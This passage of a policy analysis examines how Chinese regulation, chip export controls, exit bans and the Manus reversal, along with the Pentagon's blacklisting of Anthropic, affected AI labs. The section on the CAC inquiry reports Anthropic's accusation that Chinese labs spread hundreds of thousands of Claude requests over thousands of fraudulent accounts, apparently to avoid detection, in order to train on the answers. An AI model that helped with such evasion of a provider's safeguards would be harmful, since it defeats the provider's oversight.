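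A June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution covered seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 authors with known affiliations, 145 (53.5 per cent) had purely Chinese careers. The share among all 356 would be 41 per cent if every author without a known affiliation had worked abroad, and 65 per cent if none had. Ten of the 31 people who contributed to all seven papers had purely Chinese careers.

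OpenAlex seems to have merged some of these authors' records with those of other people who share their names. The current employers Zegart and Johnston list for the authors include a children's hospital in Boston and the drug company Otsuka. They also count DeepSeek's founder, Wenfeng Liang, among the researchers who moved repeatedly between China and the United States, although he has run a hedge fund in Hangzhou since 2015. Such errors would add false foreign careers, so the share of authors trained and employed only in China is probably higher than the study's figure.

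The same problem weakens Zegart and Johnston's claim that DeepSeek's staff were more experienced than the press had suggested. They base it on publication records, which average 61 works per author. But WIRED's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* reports that Liang said in 2023 that DeepSeek had filled most core technical jobs with people who had graduated that year or in the one or two years before. WIRED also cited a Chinese report that many of them had no industry experience. Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* describes the staff as new or recent graduates and doctoral students from top Chinese universities.

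On this evidence, DeepSeek did not rely on engineers whom the platforms had laid off. Only 17 of the 499 institutions in the authors' records were private companies, which also suggests this. That support is weak, however, because the records would not show a job at Alibaba if the engineer never published there.

The crackdown could still have helped DeepSeek indirectly. People who graduated between 2021 and 2023 and would once have joined Tencent may have found fewer openings there, or decided that the jobs were no longer secure. Jordan News reported that the job market had weakened and that more people were seeking public sector work. About 4.5 million people had applied to graduate school, 800,000 more than in 2021, and more than 2 million had applied for civil service examinations, an increase of 500,000.

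A skilled programmer who joins the civil service is unlikely to work on AI, at least for a while, but one who goes to graduate school may join a lab a few years later. Someone who began a master's degree in autumn 2022 would have been too junior for DeepSeek's first round of hiring but could have joined a lab by 2025. Nobody has shown how many people took either route because of the crackdown rather than the weak economy.

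### Telling the causes apart

The possible causes of these movements overlapped in time, but each would have affected a different group of people.

| Cause | When it was strongest | Pattern it should leave |
|---|---|---|
| Platform campaign | late 2020 to 2022 | AI staff leave Alibaba faster than Huawei, starting in 2021 |
| US visa policy | from 2018, again from 2025 | Chinese researchers on temporary US visas go home more often than permanent residents |
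| Pandemic | 2020 to 2023 | researchers of every nationality move less |
| ChatGPT | from November 2022 | AI staff leave many kinds of employer for start-ups, in the United States too |
| Weak Chinese job market | from 2022 | graduates and dismissed staff take safer jobs, including government posts |

Changes since 2025 are especially poor evidence about the crackdown. *Coming Home*, from ICAS, a Washington think tank on US–China relations, points to a new application fee for H-1B visas, which let American companies hire skilled foreigners. It also cites China's K visa, introduced in October 2025, which lets scientists and engineers work in China without a sponsor. Finally, it mentions China's one-child policy, which produced roughly 150 million only children. The oldest are now in their thirties and forties, with no siblings to share the care of ageing parents, so some engineers would be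 returning even without the crackdown.

Job histories for AI staff at Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and Inspur would best separate these causes. The records would need to start around 2018 and include the date of each move, the next employer and the country. If departures from the targeted companies rose during 2021 relative to Huawei and Inspur, which regulators spared, the crackdown would be the most likely cause. If departures rose only after November 2022, and by just as much at Huawei and Inspur, the release of ChatGPT would be a better explanation. Destinations matter as much as dates, because a researcher who moved from Alibaba to Moonshot was no loss to Chinese AI. A study should treat emigration after early 2025 separately, because reported limits on AI researchers' foreign travel mean that a low departure rate no longer shows that people want to stay.

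## Did state rules delay model releases or keep chips from the labs?

Chinese rules held up the first public chatbots for about five months in 2023, but probably did little to slow development of the models behind them. The chip shortage, caused by both Washington and Beijing, has mattered more. Washington has restricted chip sales to China since October 2022. Since the summer of 2025, Beijing has also kept out chips that Washington was willing to sell, and by November 2026 about 600,000 of them were in storage in Hong Kong.

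### Rules for chatbots

OpenAI never offered ChatGPT in mainland China, but in the weeks after its release people reached it through third-party programs inside Chinese apps. In February 2023 regulators reportedly told Tencent and Ant Group to stop offering this access, and told technology companies to report to them before launching similar services. The orders removed a foreign competitor for Chinese developers but also gave regulators a way to control their launches, two months before the CAC published its draft rules for generative AI.

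Singer and Sheehan single out Baidu among the companies that quietly lobbied against the draft and its unworkable standard of truth. Baidu had a stake because it had opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to invited users a month earlier. The draft also gave developers three months to retrain any model that had produced forbidden content.

Seven agencies, including the NDRC, issued the final Interim Measures that July. Developers had to take effective steps to improve their training data but did not have to guarantee its truth. The measures also dropped the three-month deadline and the draft's own schedule of fines. The most important change for frontier AI was an exemption for companies and institutes that develop models without offering them to the public in mainland China, which let a lab train a model of any size without seeking approval.

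A developer needs permission to offer the public a service that could shape opinion, which in practice covers any general chatbot. It must register its algorithm in the system the CAC built for recommendation algorithms and pass a security assessment. A technical standard of February 2024 sets out the tests. Staff must check at least 4,000 samples of the training data by hand and find at least 96 per cent of them acceptable. The developer needs a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must answer at least 90 per cent of a sample of those questions acceptably. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5 per cent of a set of harmless ones. Officials then test the model with their own questions.

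These tests cost little compared with training a large model. The main burden is tuning the model until it passes and waiting for officials to decide.

### How long the public waited

The first approvals came at the end of August 2023, two weeks after the Interim Measures took effect. The table shows how long three Chinese companies waited between announcing a chatbot and opening it to everyone. It includes Google's Bard for comparison because Google needed no licence to launch it in the United States.

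| Chatbot | Announced | Open to all | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie Bot (Baidu) | 16 March 2023 | 31 August 2023 | 168 days |
| SenseChat (SenseTime) | 10 April 2023 | 31 August 2023 | 143 days |
| Tongyi Qianwen (Alibaba) | 11 April 2023 | 13 September 2023 | 155 days |
| Bard (Google) | 6 February 2023 | 10 May 2023 | 93 days |

The Chinese companies waited 155 days on average, about two months longer than Google. Google used its three months to improve Bard and gradually admit users from a waiting list, and Baidu would presumably have wanted some time to do the same. A comparison with one American company is weak evidence, but it suggests that the rules account for only part of the five-month wait.

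MERICS's *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble* blames heavy state requirements for China's late start, and notes that regulators approved only eight models in the first batch. The dates don't fully support this. Baidu unveiled Ernie Bot 106 days after ChatGPT appeared, and no rule had forced it to take that long, though fear of regulators might have slowed it. Tencent had removed two chatbots from its messaging app in 2017 after they gave unpatriotic answers, and companies that had also watched the Didi case had good reason to be cautious about software whose answers they couldn't predict. But there is little public evidence that any Chinese company had a rival to ChatGPT ready in 2022 and held it back.

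Approvals soon became routine. The CAC recorded 64 services in 2023, nearly all in the last four months of the year, or roughly 15 a month. It recorded 238 in 2024, about 20 a month. These totals include many minor products and omit how long each applicant waited and how many failed, so they are better evidence that approvals continued than that waits were short.

### Did late releases make the models worse?

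A lab can lose months of sales to a delayed release without losing any capability. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but chose not to release it until the following March. That was seven months, longer than Baidu had to wait, and OpenAI was still well ahead of everyone at release.

Release delays distort measurements of the capability lag, because most count from release dates. If regulators hold a finished model for five months, it looks five months further behind than it is. This could have inflated the measured Chinese lag in 2023, but it is a poor explanation for the 14-month peak in May 2024, because the CAC was approving several services a week by then.

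Developers could also publish models without waiting for the CAC to approve a chatbot. Tsinghua's ChatGLM-6B was available to download in March 2023, and Alibaba released the weights of a small Qwen model in early August, six weeks before it opened its own chatbot to the public.

The best argument that late releases slow capability is that they delay user feedback. People rate a chatbot's answers and rephrase questions it has misunderstood, and the developer can train the next version on this feedback. If improvement depends on it, a five-month delay in release also delays that learning by five months, and the loss compounds.

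Chinese experience gives this argument little support. Baidu was in the first group to open and had one of the largest early audiences, yet none of its models is among the six that Stanford HAI labelled as leading the Chinese field since 2023. DeepSeek reached the frontier with a far smaller chat business. Much of the training for its R1 model used mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check, and such training needs no users. OpenAI used a few dozen paid contractors to help teach ChatGPT's predecessors to follow instructions.

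Feedback may matter more for tools that carry out long tasks, where Chinese models are weakest, because developers learn a lot from watching such tools fail on real work. The 2023 rules didn't cut Chinese labs off from this feedback, but Beijing's proposed limits on overseas access to Chinese models might. Meanwhile, Chinese labs have become more sheltered from Western rivals. MERICS notes that when OpenAI blocked Chinese programmers from its services, Chinese companies rushed to offer them discounts.

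### Short of chips before the controls

Chinese teams were short of compute well before the United States restricted chip sales. Huawei's PanGu-α and Alibaba's PLUG came out in April 2021, 18 months before the export controls. Ding and Xiao report that Huawei stopped training the largest version of PanGu-α after 40 billion tokens (fragments of text). OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on 300 billion.

Alibaba cut PLUG's training from 120 days to 35. Even the full run, on 128 Nvidia A100 chips, would have used only about 1,464 petaFLOP/s-days (427 × 120/35), or 40 per cent of GPT-3's total. A100s were on open sale in China that year, and the hedge fund High-Flyer bought about 10,000. Alibaba was large enough to buy more than 128, so using that number was a budget decision.

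In September 2020, American rules stopped the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making Huawei's processors, so Huawei had a fixed stock of its Ascend 910 chips when it trained PanGu-α on 2,048 of them. American pressure may therefore have limited one Chinese lab two years before the 2022 export controls, which are usually blamed for such limits.

Almost all other developers used Nvidia's chips. Only three of the 26 models that Ding and Xiao studied came with an explicit statement that they were trained without Nvidia chips.

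### What Washington restricted

The US rules of October 2022 stopped Nvidia from selling the A100 and its faster successor, the H100, to China. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which met the limits by having slower connections between chips. Washington banned those a year later. Nvidia then designed the H20, which was much weaker at calculation but had plenty of fast memory, making it suitable for inference (running a finished model). The Trump administration blocked the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again that summer.

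Each gap between rules let Chinese companies stockpile chips. DeepSeek trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 2,048 H800s, a chip that was legal to export for only about a year. This fits Singer and Sheehan's view that the controls had a modest effect at first. But they wrote in July 2025, and a stockpile becomes less useful each year as rivals move to newer chips.

After a summit with Xi in 2025, Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a stronger chip than any Nvidia could previously sell in China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) dates the formal change to January 2026, when officials began to review applications individually. Washington approved exports of 879,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to congressional committee figures in Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved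 Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Of these, 150,000 were for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu. Officials approved about a quarter of the 3.4 million chips that companies had asked to ship. The requests may overstate real demand, since buyers who expect rationing tend to ask for more than they need.

Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule against using these rentals to get round the controls, and it took effect on 19 November. A law firm's guide, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains that exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered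 in China.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second and so scores about 15,800, which puts the threshold at about 760 H200s, counted across all the linked data centres that serve Chinese customers. Data centres already above it have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

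### What Beijing kept out

Beijing began discouraging purchases of American chips when Chinese companies still had few to choose from. SemiWiki's *Difficulties training the start-up's latest model with Huawei's Ascend chips*, an industry forum post with notes on an August 2025 *Financial Times* report, says that officials were trying to help Huawei's sales by making technology companies justify their orders for the H20. The H20 was weak enough that this probably reduced the labs' training capacity only a little, though it left them with fewer chips for serving customers.

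The H200 was a more serious loss. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reported that Beijing deliberately restricted purchases after Washington approved the chip, then planned in July to let selected companies buy limited numbers if they could explain why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs. Analysts saw this as a way to "temporarily ease the frontier training bottleneck" while domestic chipmakers caught up. The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) added that most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland.

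AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that by early November several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, while roughly 600,000 were still in Hong Kong. It also reports that a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier. Buyers would not pay that much if Chinese chips were a good substitute.

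As a rough calculation, suppose a lab gets half the maximum speed out of its 10,000 H200s, about what Baidu's researchers got from older chips in 2021. The chips would perform 5 × 10^18 operations a second and could repeat GPT-4's training, estimated at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, in about seven weeks. A run 50 times as large would take almost seven years. The 600,000 missing chips in Hong Kong could finish that larger run in about six weeks if one company owned them all and could make them work together, but no company could. A tenth of them would take a little over a year.

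On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive said that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-family chips to China in the previous quarter and was no longer shipping them. She did not say why shipments had stopped.

### DeepSeek and the Huawei chips

The clearest reported case of Beijing slowing a frontier model is DeepSeek's R2. After R1's success in January 2025, regulators encouraged DeepSeek to move from Nvidia to Huawei's Ascend processors, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*, which cites the *Financial Times*. Even with Huawei engineers at its offices, DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run on the Ascend chips. It went back to Nvidia for training and kept the Huawei chips for inference. Investing.com's *DeepSeek delays new AI model amid Huawei chip issues* (2025), drawing on the same report,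 gives the failure as the main reason R2 missed its planned May launch.

The report relied on three unnamed people, but its account of the trouble is plausible. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips exchanging results for weeks, so one unstable chip or slow connection can hold up all the others. The SemiWiki notes list both weaknesses in Huawei's chips, along with poorer software. Inference is much less vulnerable because it divides easily into small separate jobs.

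R2 was about three months late by the time of the report in mid-August. DeepSeek released V3.2 in December and V4 Pro in April 2026. Not all of that time can be attributed to Beijing's advice, since difficult models often run late for other reasons. The delay hurt DeepSeek more than it hurt China, because Alibaba and Moonshot released strong models in the meantime.

DeepSeek has kept trying to train its models on Chinese chips. By June 2026 engineers had used Huawei chips to refine a DeepSeek model, a later and lighter stage of training, but Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, noted that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training in general. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reported that Liang Wenfeng had told investors that training on more domestic chips was a major priority,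 and that he expected Huawei's first training chips as early as the last quarter of 2026. Those chips are meant to be the main hardware for DeepSeek's next major model, according to Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*.

In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) consider Huawei's software mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028 or even 2027. They say DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs", while Huawei has no frontier lab of its own to prove its chips. If they are right, the failed R2 run was partly worthwhile, because DeepSeek's engineers will have learned things from it that no Nvidia customer needed to know. V5 will be a much better test of whether they are right than anything published so far.

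### Washington or Beijing?

Chinese AI executives have mostly blamed Washington. In a podcast published on 3 April 2024, Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said that China was "probably two years behind the top [large language] models" (Digital Commerce 360, 2024). He gave the American chip curbs as part of the reason, though people often repeat the remark as if they were the only one. Le, in *Chinese firms lag behind US peers in AI development 'by two years'*, quotes him as saying that the curbs had "definitely affected" Chinese companies, including Alibaba.

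Tsai's estimate of two years was longer than the gap in published models, which peaked at 14 months in May 2024. But counted from the end of GPT-4's training, the gap was already 20 months in April 2024, so he was not far wrong if he meant what OpenAI had internally. His explanation needs more caution, because he could criticise American policy freely but Beijing's only at some risk, and because Alibaba had cut its capital spending while it could still legally buy the H800.

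In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American labs in the next three to five years below 20 per cent. He too pointed to compute, saying that serving customers used up most of his team's supply, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts of it to research. Chinese labs could still be only a short way behind, since following closely is easier than getting ahead.

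Lin's complaint also suggests why Beijing's limits may have hurt the labs less than the number of chips implies. Officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors for inference and save the H200s for training. If the Chinese chips are good enough to serve customers, this frees scarce Nvidia chips for research.

In 2026, companies sought 3.4 million chips, Washington approved 879,000, and The Information estimated in July that Beijing might admit fewer than 200,000. By these rough figures, Washington's limit cut about 2.5 million chips and Beijing's about 700,000, or roughly a fifth of the total shortfall. But if Beijing admitted only 200,000, further American approvals would not have brought more chips to the mainland, while Beijing could have let in several hundred thousand more that Washington had already approved. Beijing's limit therefore determined the supply of H200s on the mainland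 in 2026. The constraint on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips was Washington's ban, which is still in place.

Beijing's policy is partly a response to Washington's. Beijing had seen the American rules change in 2022, 2023 and twice in 2025, so it had reason to doubt that supplies would last, and Nvidia's decision to stop shipping in November 2026 would have strengthened that doubt. American controls therefore probably caused most of China's shortage of compute since 2022, including some of the shortage that Beijing imposed. The campaign against the platforms contributed very little, because it had ended before either government began to ration chips for AI.

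The capability lag narrowed during 2026, which makes the harm from that year's restrictions hard to see. Models released in 2026 relied on older chip stocks and on chips that Chinese companies could rent abroad. Beijing is now keeping most H200s out of the mainland, and Washington limits Chinese companies' use of them elsewhere, so any effect of the shortage should be clearer in the models of 2027.

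## What happens when a government acts against AI labs themselves?

China's campaign of 2020 to 2022 targeted platform companies, some of which also did AI research. Since early 2025 Beijing has been acting on the AI labs directly, mainly to stop their people, money and technology from leaving the country. In the United States, the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March 2026 after it refused to lift two limits on military use of its models. Progress on the best models has not visibly slowed in either country as a result. This is fairly good evidence about the American case, which involved one company with other customers and access to the courts, but weak evidence about the Chinese case, because most of Beijing's controls are less than a year old.

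### How Beijing guarded DeepSeek and took back Manus

Within weeks of R1's success, DeepSeek was regarded in China as close to a national treasure, according to The Information. Three people familiar with the company said in March 2025 that executives had barred some of its model developers from traveling abroad freely. Two others said that officials in Zhejiang province, where its parent company is based, had begun screening potential investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders.

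It is unclear who wanted the travel limits. NDTV reported that DeepSeek's parent company, High-Flyer, was holding the passports of key researchers. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* noted that the order could have come from the company or from the authorities. Any firm whose engineers are in demand has its own reasons to keep them from foreign recruiters. The investor screening is better evidence of state control, because officials carried it out themselves.

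Beijing went much further with Manus, whose AI agent carries out tasks such as market research and coding largely by itself. Manus was not competing to train the most capable models, so losing it would have done little to slow China's progress at the frontier. But Chinese state media had celebrated it as the country's next DeepSeek.

Bloomberg's *China to curb US investment in tech companies after Meta deal* gives the history of Manus. The company launched its agent in March 2025. A month later its parent raised $75 million at a $500 million valuation in a round led by Benchmark, a Silicon Valley investor, and the US Treasury began to examine whether the investment broke American rules on sensitive technology. In July Manus moved its China-based staff to Singapore and cut dozens of jobs. In December Meta announced it was buying the company for $2 billion.

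Beijing opened an investigation soon after the announcement. By March 2026 it had barred two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China, and on 27 April the NDRC ordered Meta to undo the purchase. The one-sentence order gave no reasons. The law firm O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) describes the order as the first time China had used its security review of foreign investment to reverse a completed deal. The order referred to the Manus "project" without naming a legal entity, apparently so that the company's registration in Singapore would not protect it.

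O'Melveny also explains why officials chose the security review over the other tools they had considered. Rules on technology exports and on sending data abroad could not change who owned the company. Merger control could, but the competition regulator would have needed evidence of harm to competition and would have had to publish a reasoned decision. The security review let the NDRC act quickly and without explanation.

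The order probably did little to keep Manus's technology from Meta, which had already absorbed the company's operations. Meta can return the shares, but its engineers will still know what they learned. The order matters more for its effect on future founders and investors. If the $500 million valuation included the new money, Benchmark's round bought 15 per cent of Manus, a stake worth $300 million at Meta's price eight months later. An investor who thinks Beijing may reverse such a sale will pay less for a Chinese start-up, or will want it to leave China before it becomes well known.

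### Controls on money, travel and access to models

Three days before the Manus order, Bloomberg reported that Chinese agencies had told several private firms, including Moonshot and another start-up, StepFun, to refuse American capital unless the government approved it. Regulators had also decided that ByteDance should not approve sales of existing shares to American investors without permission. At about the same time, Beijing restricted Hong Kong listings by Chinese businesses that hold their assets through a company registered overseas. StepFun, which was considering a $500 million listing there, began to dismantle its overseas entities, a process that could take months and carry a large tax bill.

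Travel restrictions on AI staff also spread beyond DeepSeek. In May, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that leading AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba, now needed official approval to go abroad. Beijing had long applied such limits to executives of state-owned companies and scientists in sensitive fields. In September the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, relaying a Bloomberg report, wrote that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. This was not a blanket ban, and it was unclear how many families it covered. Officials reportedly plan to add more people over time.

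Premier Li Qiang signed a separate set of rules on exit and entry in July, and they took effect on 15 September. Xinhua's English announcement, *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), focused on safety alerts for tourists and did not mention technology. But Article 4 of the full text, translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), lets the commerce ministry and other central departments bar Chinese citizens from leaving if they have broken rules on technology exports in a way that may endanger the country's industrial or technological security. Exit bans for document fraud or crimes abroad last from six months to three years, but Article 4 sets no time limit on bans for technology offences.

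Article 6 requires officials to tell the person in writing why they imposed the ban and how to challenge it, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation. Because the ban on technology offenders exists to protect security, officials could invoke the exception in almost any such case. Similarly, Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, said in AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that the offences "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted".

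Song and Guan (2026), two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, read the rules more narrowly. They stress that officials must find a violation and cannot bar people from leaving merely because of their job or employer. They also say the rules create no general system of exit approval. If they are right, the travel approvals that Bloomberg described need another legal basis, because those approvals apply to people who have not been accused of anything. Officials probably use the published rules for offenders and private instructions for everyone they consider valuable.

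The published rule also formalized a practice Beijing had already begun. CISTEC, a Japanese body that advises companies on export controls, observes that Article 4 gives a clear legal basis for exit bans like the one on Manus's chief executive, which came half a year before the rule took effect. Song and Guan advise companies to be especially careful when a core team relocates, when staff join a foreign competitor, or when a change of control would move technology abroad. Manus had moved its team and changed owners within six months.

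The measure that would affect frontier models most directly is still only a proposal. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a July Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, says that the Ministry of Commerce had met companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) to discuss limiting foreign use of their most advanced models. The talks covered both closed and open-weight models, including some unreleased ones. Officials also raised the idea of treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences. The limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether they would take effect at all.

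A discussion among Chinese legal experts in May gives some idea of what such limits might look like. According to a summary in a journal of the Supreme People's Court, they suggested a simple filing for basic open-source tools and a security review for more advanced ones. Developers would have to keep the most sensitive frontier models in China or not release them at all.

Most of what outsiders know about these measures comes from unnamed sources.

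| Date | Measure | Known from |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Zhejiang officials screen DeepSeek's investors | press reports |
| April 2026 | NDRC tells AI firms to refuse unapproved US capital | press reports |
| April 2026 | NDRC orders Meta to undo the Manus purchase | official order |
| May 2026 | Top AI staff at private firms need approval to travel | press reports |
| June to July 2026 | Talks on limiting foreign access to top models | press reports |
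| September 2026 | Exit bans for breaking technology-export rules | official regulation |
| September 2026 | Some families of AI executives need approval to travel | press reports |
| September 2026 | CAC questions staff at DeepSeek and Moonshot | press reports |

Secrecy makes the controls harder to measure. It probably also makes them more intimidating, because companies can't read the rules to work out how to stay within them. StepFun and Moonshot had to rely on what officials told them.

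### The inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot

The CAC's inquiry is the measure that most resembles the earlier campaign. It began with a 154-page report that Anthropic published on 10 September 2026, which accused seven Chinese labs of passing their customers' requests to its Claude models and collecting the answers to train their own models. The CAC summoned all seven, then concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. The CAC was concerned that sensitive data from Chinese users might have reached Anthropic.

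The choice of targets suggests that officials cared about the data and not the copying. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) adds up Anthropic's figures to roughly 190 million exchanges, with Alibaba accounting for more than 151 million, or about four-fifths. Moonshot had about 23 million and DeepSeek a little over 12 million, all of them within 14 days in July. One of the reporters who broke the story said the CAC had focused on Moonshot and DeepSeek because of the examples in Anthropic's report. By 22 September, investigators had questioned staff at both companies but had not decided on a penalty. Neither company had commented, and Anthropic, as a competitor, has an interest in how people see its accusations.

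The CAC can seriously damage a company, as it did Didi, and can order a product withdrawn without a court's permission. Moonshot has kept working, and it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro a month after the inquiry became public.

Even a mild outcome could indirectly affect capability. If Anthropic's account is accurate and the CAC makes the labs stop sending requests to Claude, they will lose a source of training data they were taking some trouble to obtain. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 requests from Moonshot in one ten-day period, spread over 5,380 fraudulent accounts (about 56 per account), presumably to avoid detection. The loss would hurt more if Chinese labs depend on copying than if they use it as a shortcut, and how much they depend on it is one of the larger unknowns in the subject.

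### Why these are controls on leaving

Most of these measures restrict what leaves China rather than punish the labs. A lab that raises its capital in China, keeps its staff there and sells to Chinese customers would lose very little under the controls on travel and investment. Alibaba's 2021 fine, by contrast, was for past conduct, and the company could not have recovered the money by complying later. The exit bans on the founders of Manus were harsh on them personally, but the rest of the order was an attempt to get the company back.

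Officials seem to have imposed the controls because they value the labs highly. According to another account of the Bloomberg report, on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, Beijing turned to the private sector because much of China's elite AI talent has emerged there since ChatGPT. Beijing was also partly copying Washington. American rules had restricted investment in Chinese AI since 2025, and in June 2026 the Trump administration briefly limited foreigners' access to Anthropic's best models.

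This does not fit well with Singer and Sheehan's theory that Chinese leaders tighten control when they feel strong and loosen it when they feel behind. Reuters' sources said in July that Chinese officials were deeply worried about Anthropic's Mythos, a model designed for cybersecurity work, and that Washington might use it against China. They were tightening control over their own labs in the same months. Singer and Sheehan based their theory on rules about content, data and corporate power, and fear of falling behind may well lead officials to loosen those. But fear of losing the people and models that are supposed to close the gap seems to lead them to tighten control.

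### How keeping assets in could slow the labs

A ban on leaving the country changes the decisions of people it does not yet cover. Bloomberg's report suggested that ambitious AI specialists may have to choose between staying in China for good and leaving early in their careers. A researcher can still emigrate as a student or junior engineer, before officials take an interest. Those who expect to become important have the most reason to do so, and they are the people Beijing wants to keep.

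The rules could also discourage researchers who are already abroad from returning. One of the few returnees Sheehan and Zhuang traced founded Moonshot. A similar person who went home today could lose the freedom to leave again, and perhaps their spouse and children could too. Two or three fewer returnees would not show up in any talent survey, but might still matter a great deal to a country's best model.

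Prior (2026), in *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms*, quotes two specialists who expect the controls to backfire. Alicia Garcia-Herrero, chief Asia-Pacific economist at the French bank Natixis, thinks that restricting skilled workers will do more harm than restricting money: "You cannot easily replace a process engineer who cannot board a plane". Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, warns that the measures could damage confidence and speed up the capital flight they are meant to stop. These are predictions, and neither concerns AI labs in particular. Travel limits hinder a process engineer who needs to visit a foreign factory more than a researcher who trains models on servers in China.

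The effect on funding depends on the lab. Moonshot was seeking up to $1 billion in early 2026, about 8 per cent of private investment in Chinese AI in 2025 by Stanford's count. ByteDance and Alibaba can pay for research out of their earnings, and DeepSeek began with a hedge fund's profits. Washington had already discouraged some American investors, so Beijing's guidance removed only those still willing and legally able to invest. Chinese state funds and local stock markets can replace part of that money, since AI is now an approved industry.

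Limits on open-weight releases might matter more. Chinese labs have won users abroad by letting anyone download their models, and foreign developers who build on those models find faults and suggest improvements. Chinese labs also learn from one another by studying each other's published models. A rule that let labs share their best models only inside China would preserve some of that exchange, but it is difficult to publish a file for just one country. A strict rule would probably lead to closed models and slower borrowing between labs.

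Such a rule would also distort the evidence. Agencies such as CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute can test Chinese models because they have access to them. If the strongest models were unavailable abroad, the measured capability lag would grow even if Chinese AI were advancing as fast as before.

There is no sign of a slowdown so far. Moonshot published the weights of two leading models after the talks on limiting access, and the gap with the United States narrowed during 2026. But the teams and budgets behind those models were in place before the spring, and the controls might even have helped in the short run by keeping the teams together. Any harm should appear first in where new companies register and where Chinese doctoral students in America take jobs, and only some years later in the quality of models.

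### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but the two sides then disagreed about how the military could use Claude. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company wanted assurances that nobody would use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes.

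After months of negotiation failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026 under two laws. He also ordered military contractors to stop all business with the company, and Trump banned its products across the government. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the designation unprecedented.

Anthropic said that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. In court it argued that the Pentagon had acted arbitrarily, exceeded its legal powers and punished the company for its opinions. Hegseth argued that a supplier's restrictions could compromise military operations. He and Trump had also publicly accused the company of endangering American lives for the sake of ideology.

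Because Hegseth had relied on two laws, Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and the courts ruled differently. In August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down one designation as retaliation for the company's views. Lin found no meaningful threat to national security in Anthropic's products, Kelley reported. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, rejected the claim of retaliation and warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. The majority found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its decision (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

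The courts disagreed partly about motive, but the meaning of "supply-chain risk" is also in dispute. On a narrow view, the term covers suppliers who might sabotage what they sell, for example on behalf of a foreign power. On a broad view, it covers any supplier whose product might fail the military when needed, whatever the reason. Anthropic's lawyers pressed the narrow view on 13 October, when they asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes their complaint that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. They also argued that Hegseth had not given the company the notice and chance to reply that Congress requires.

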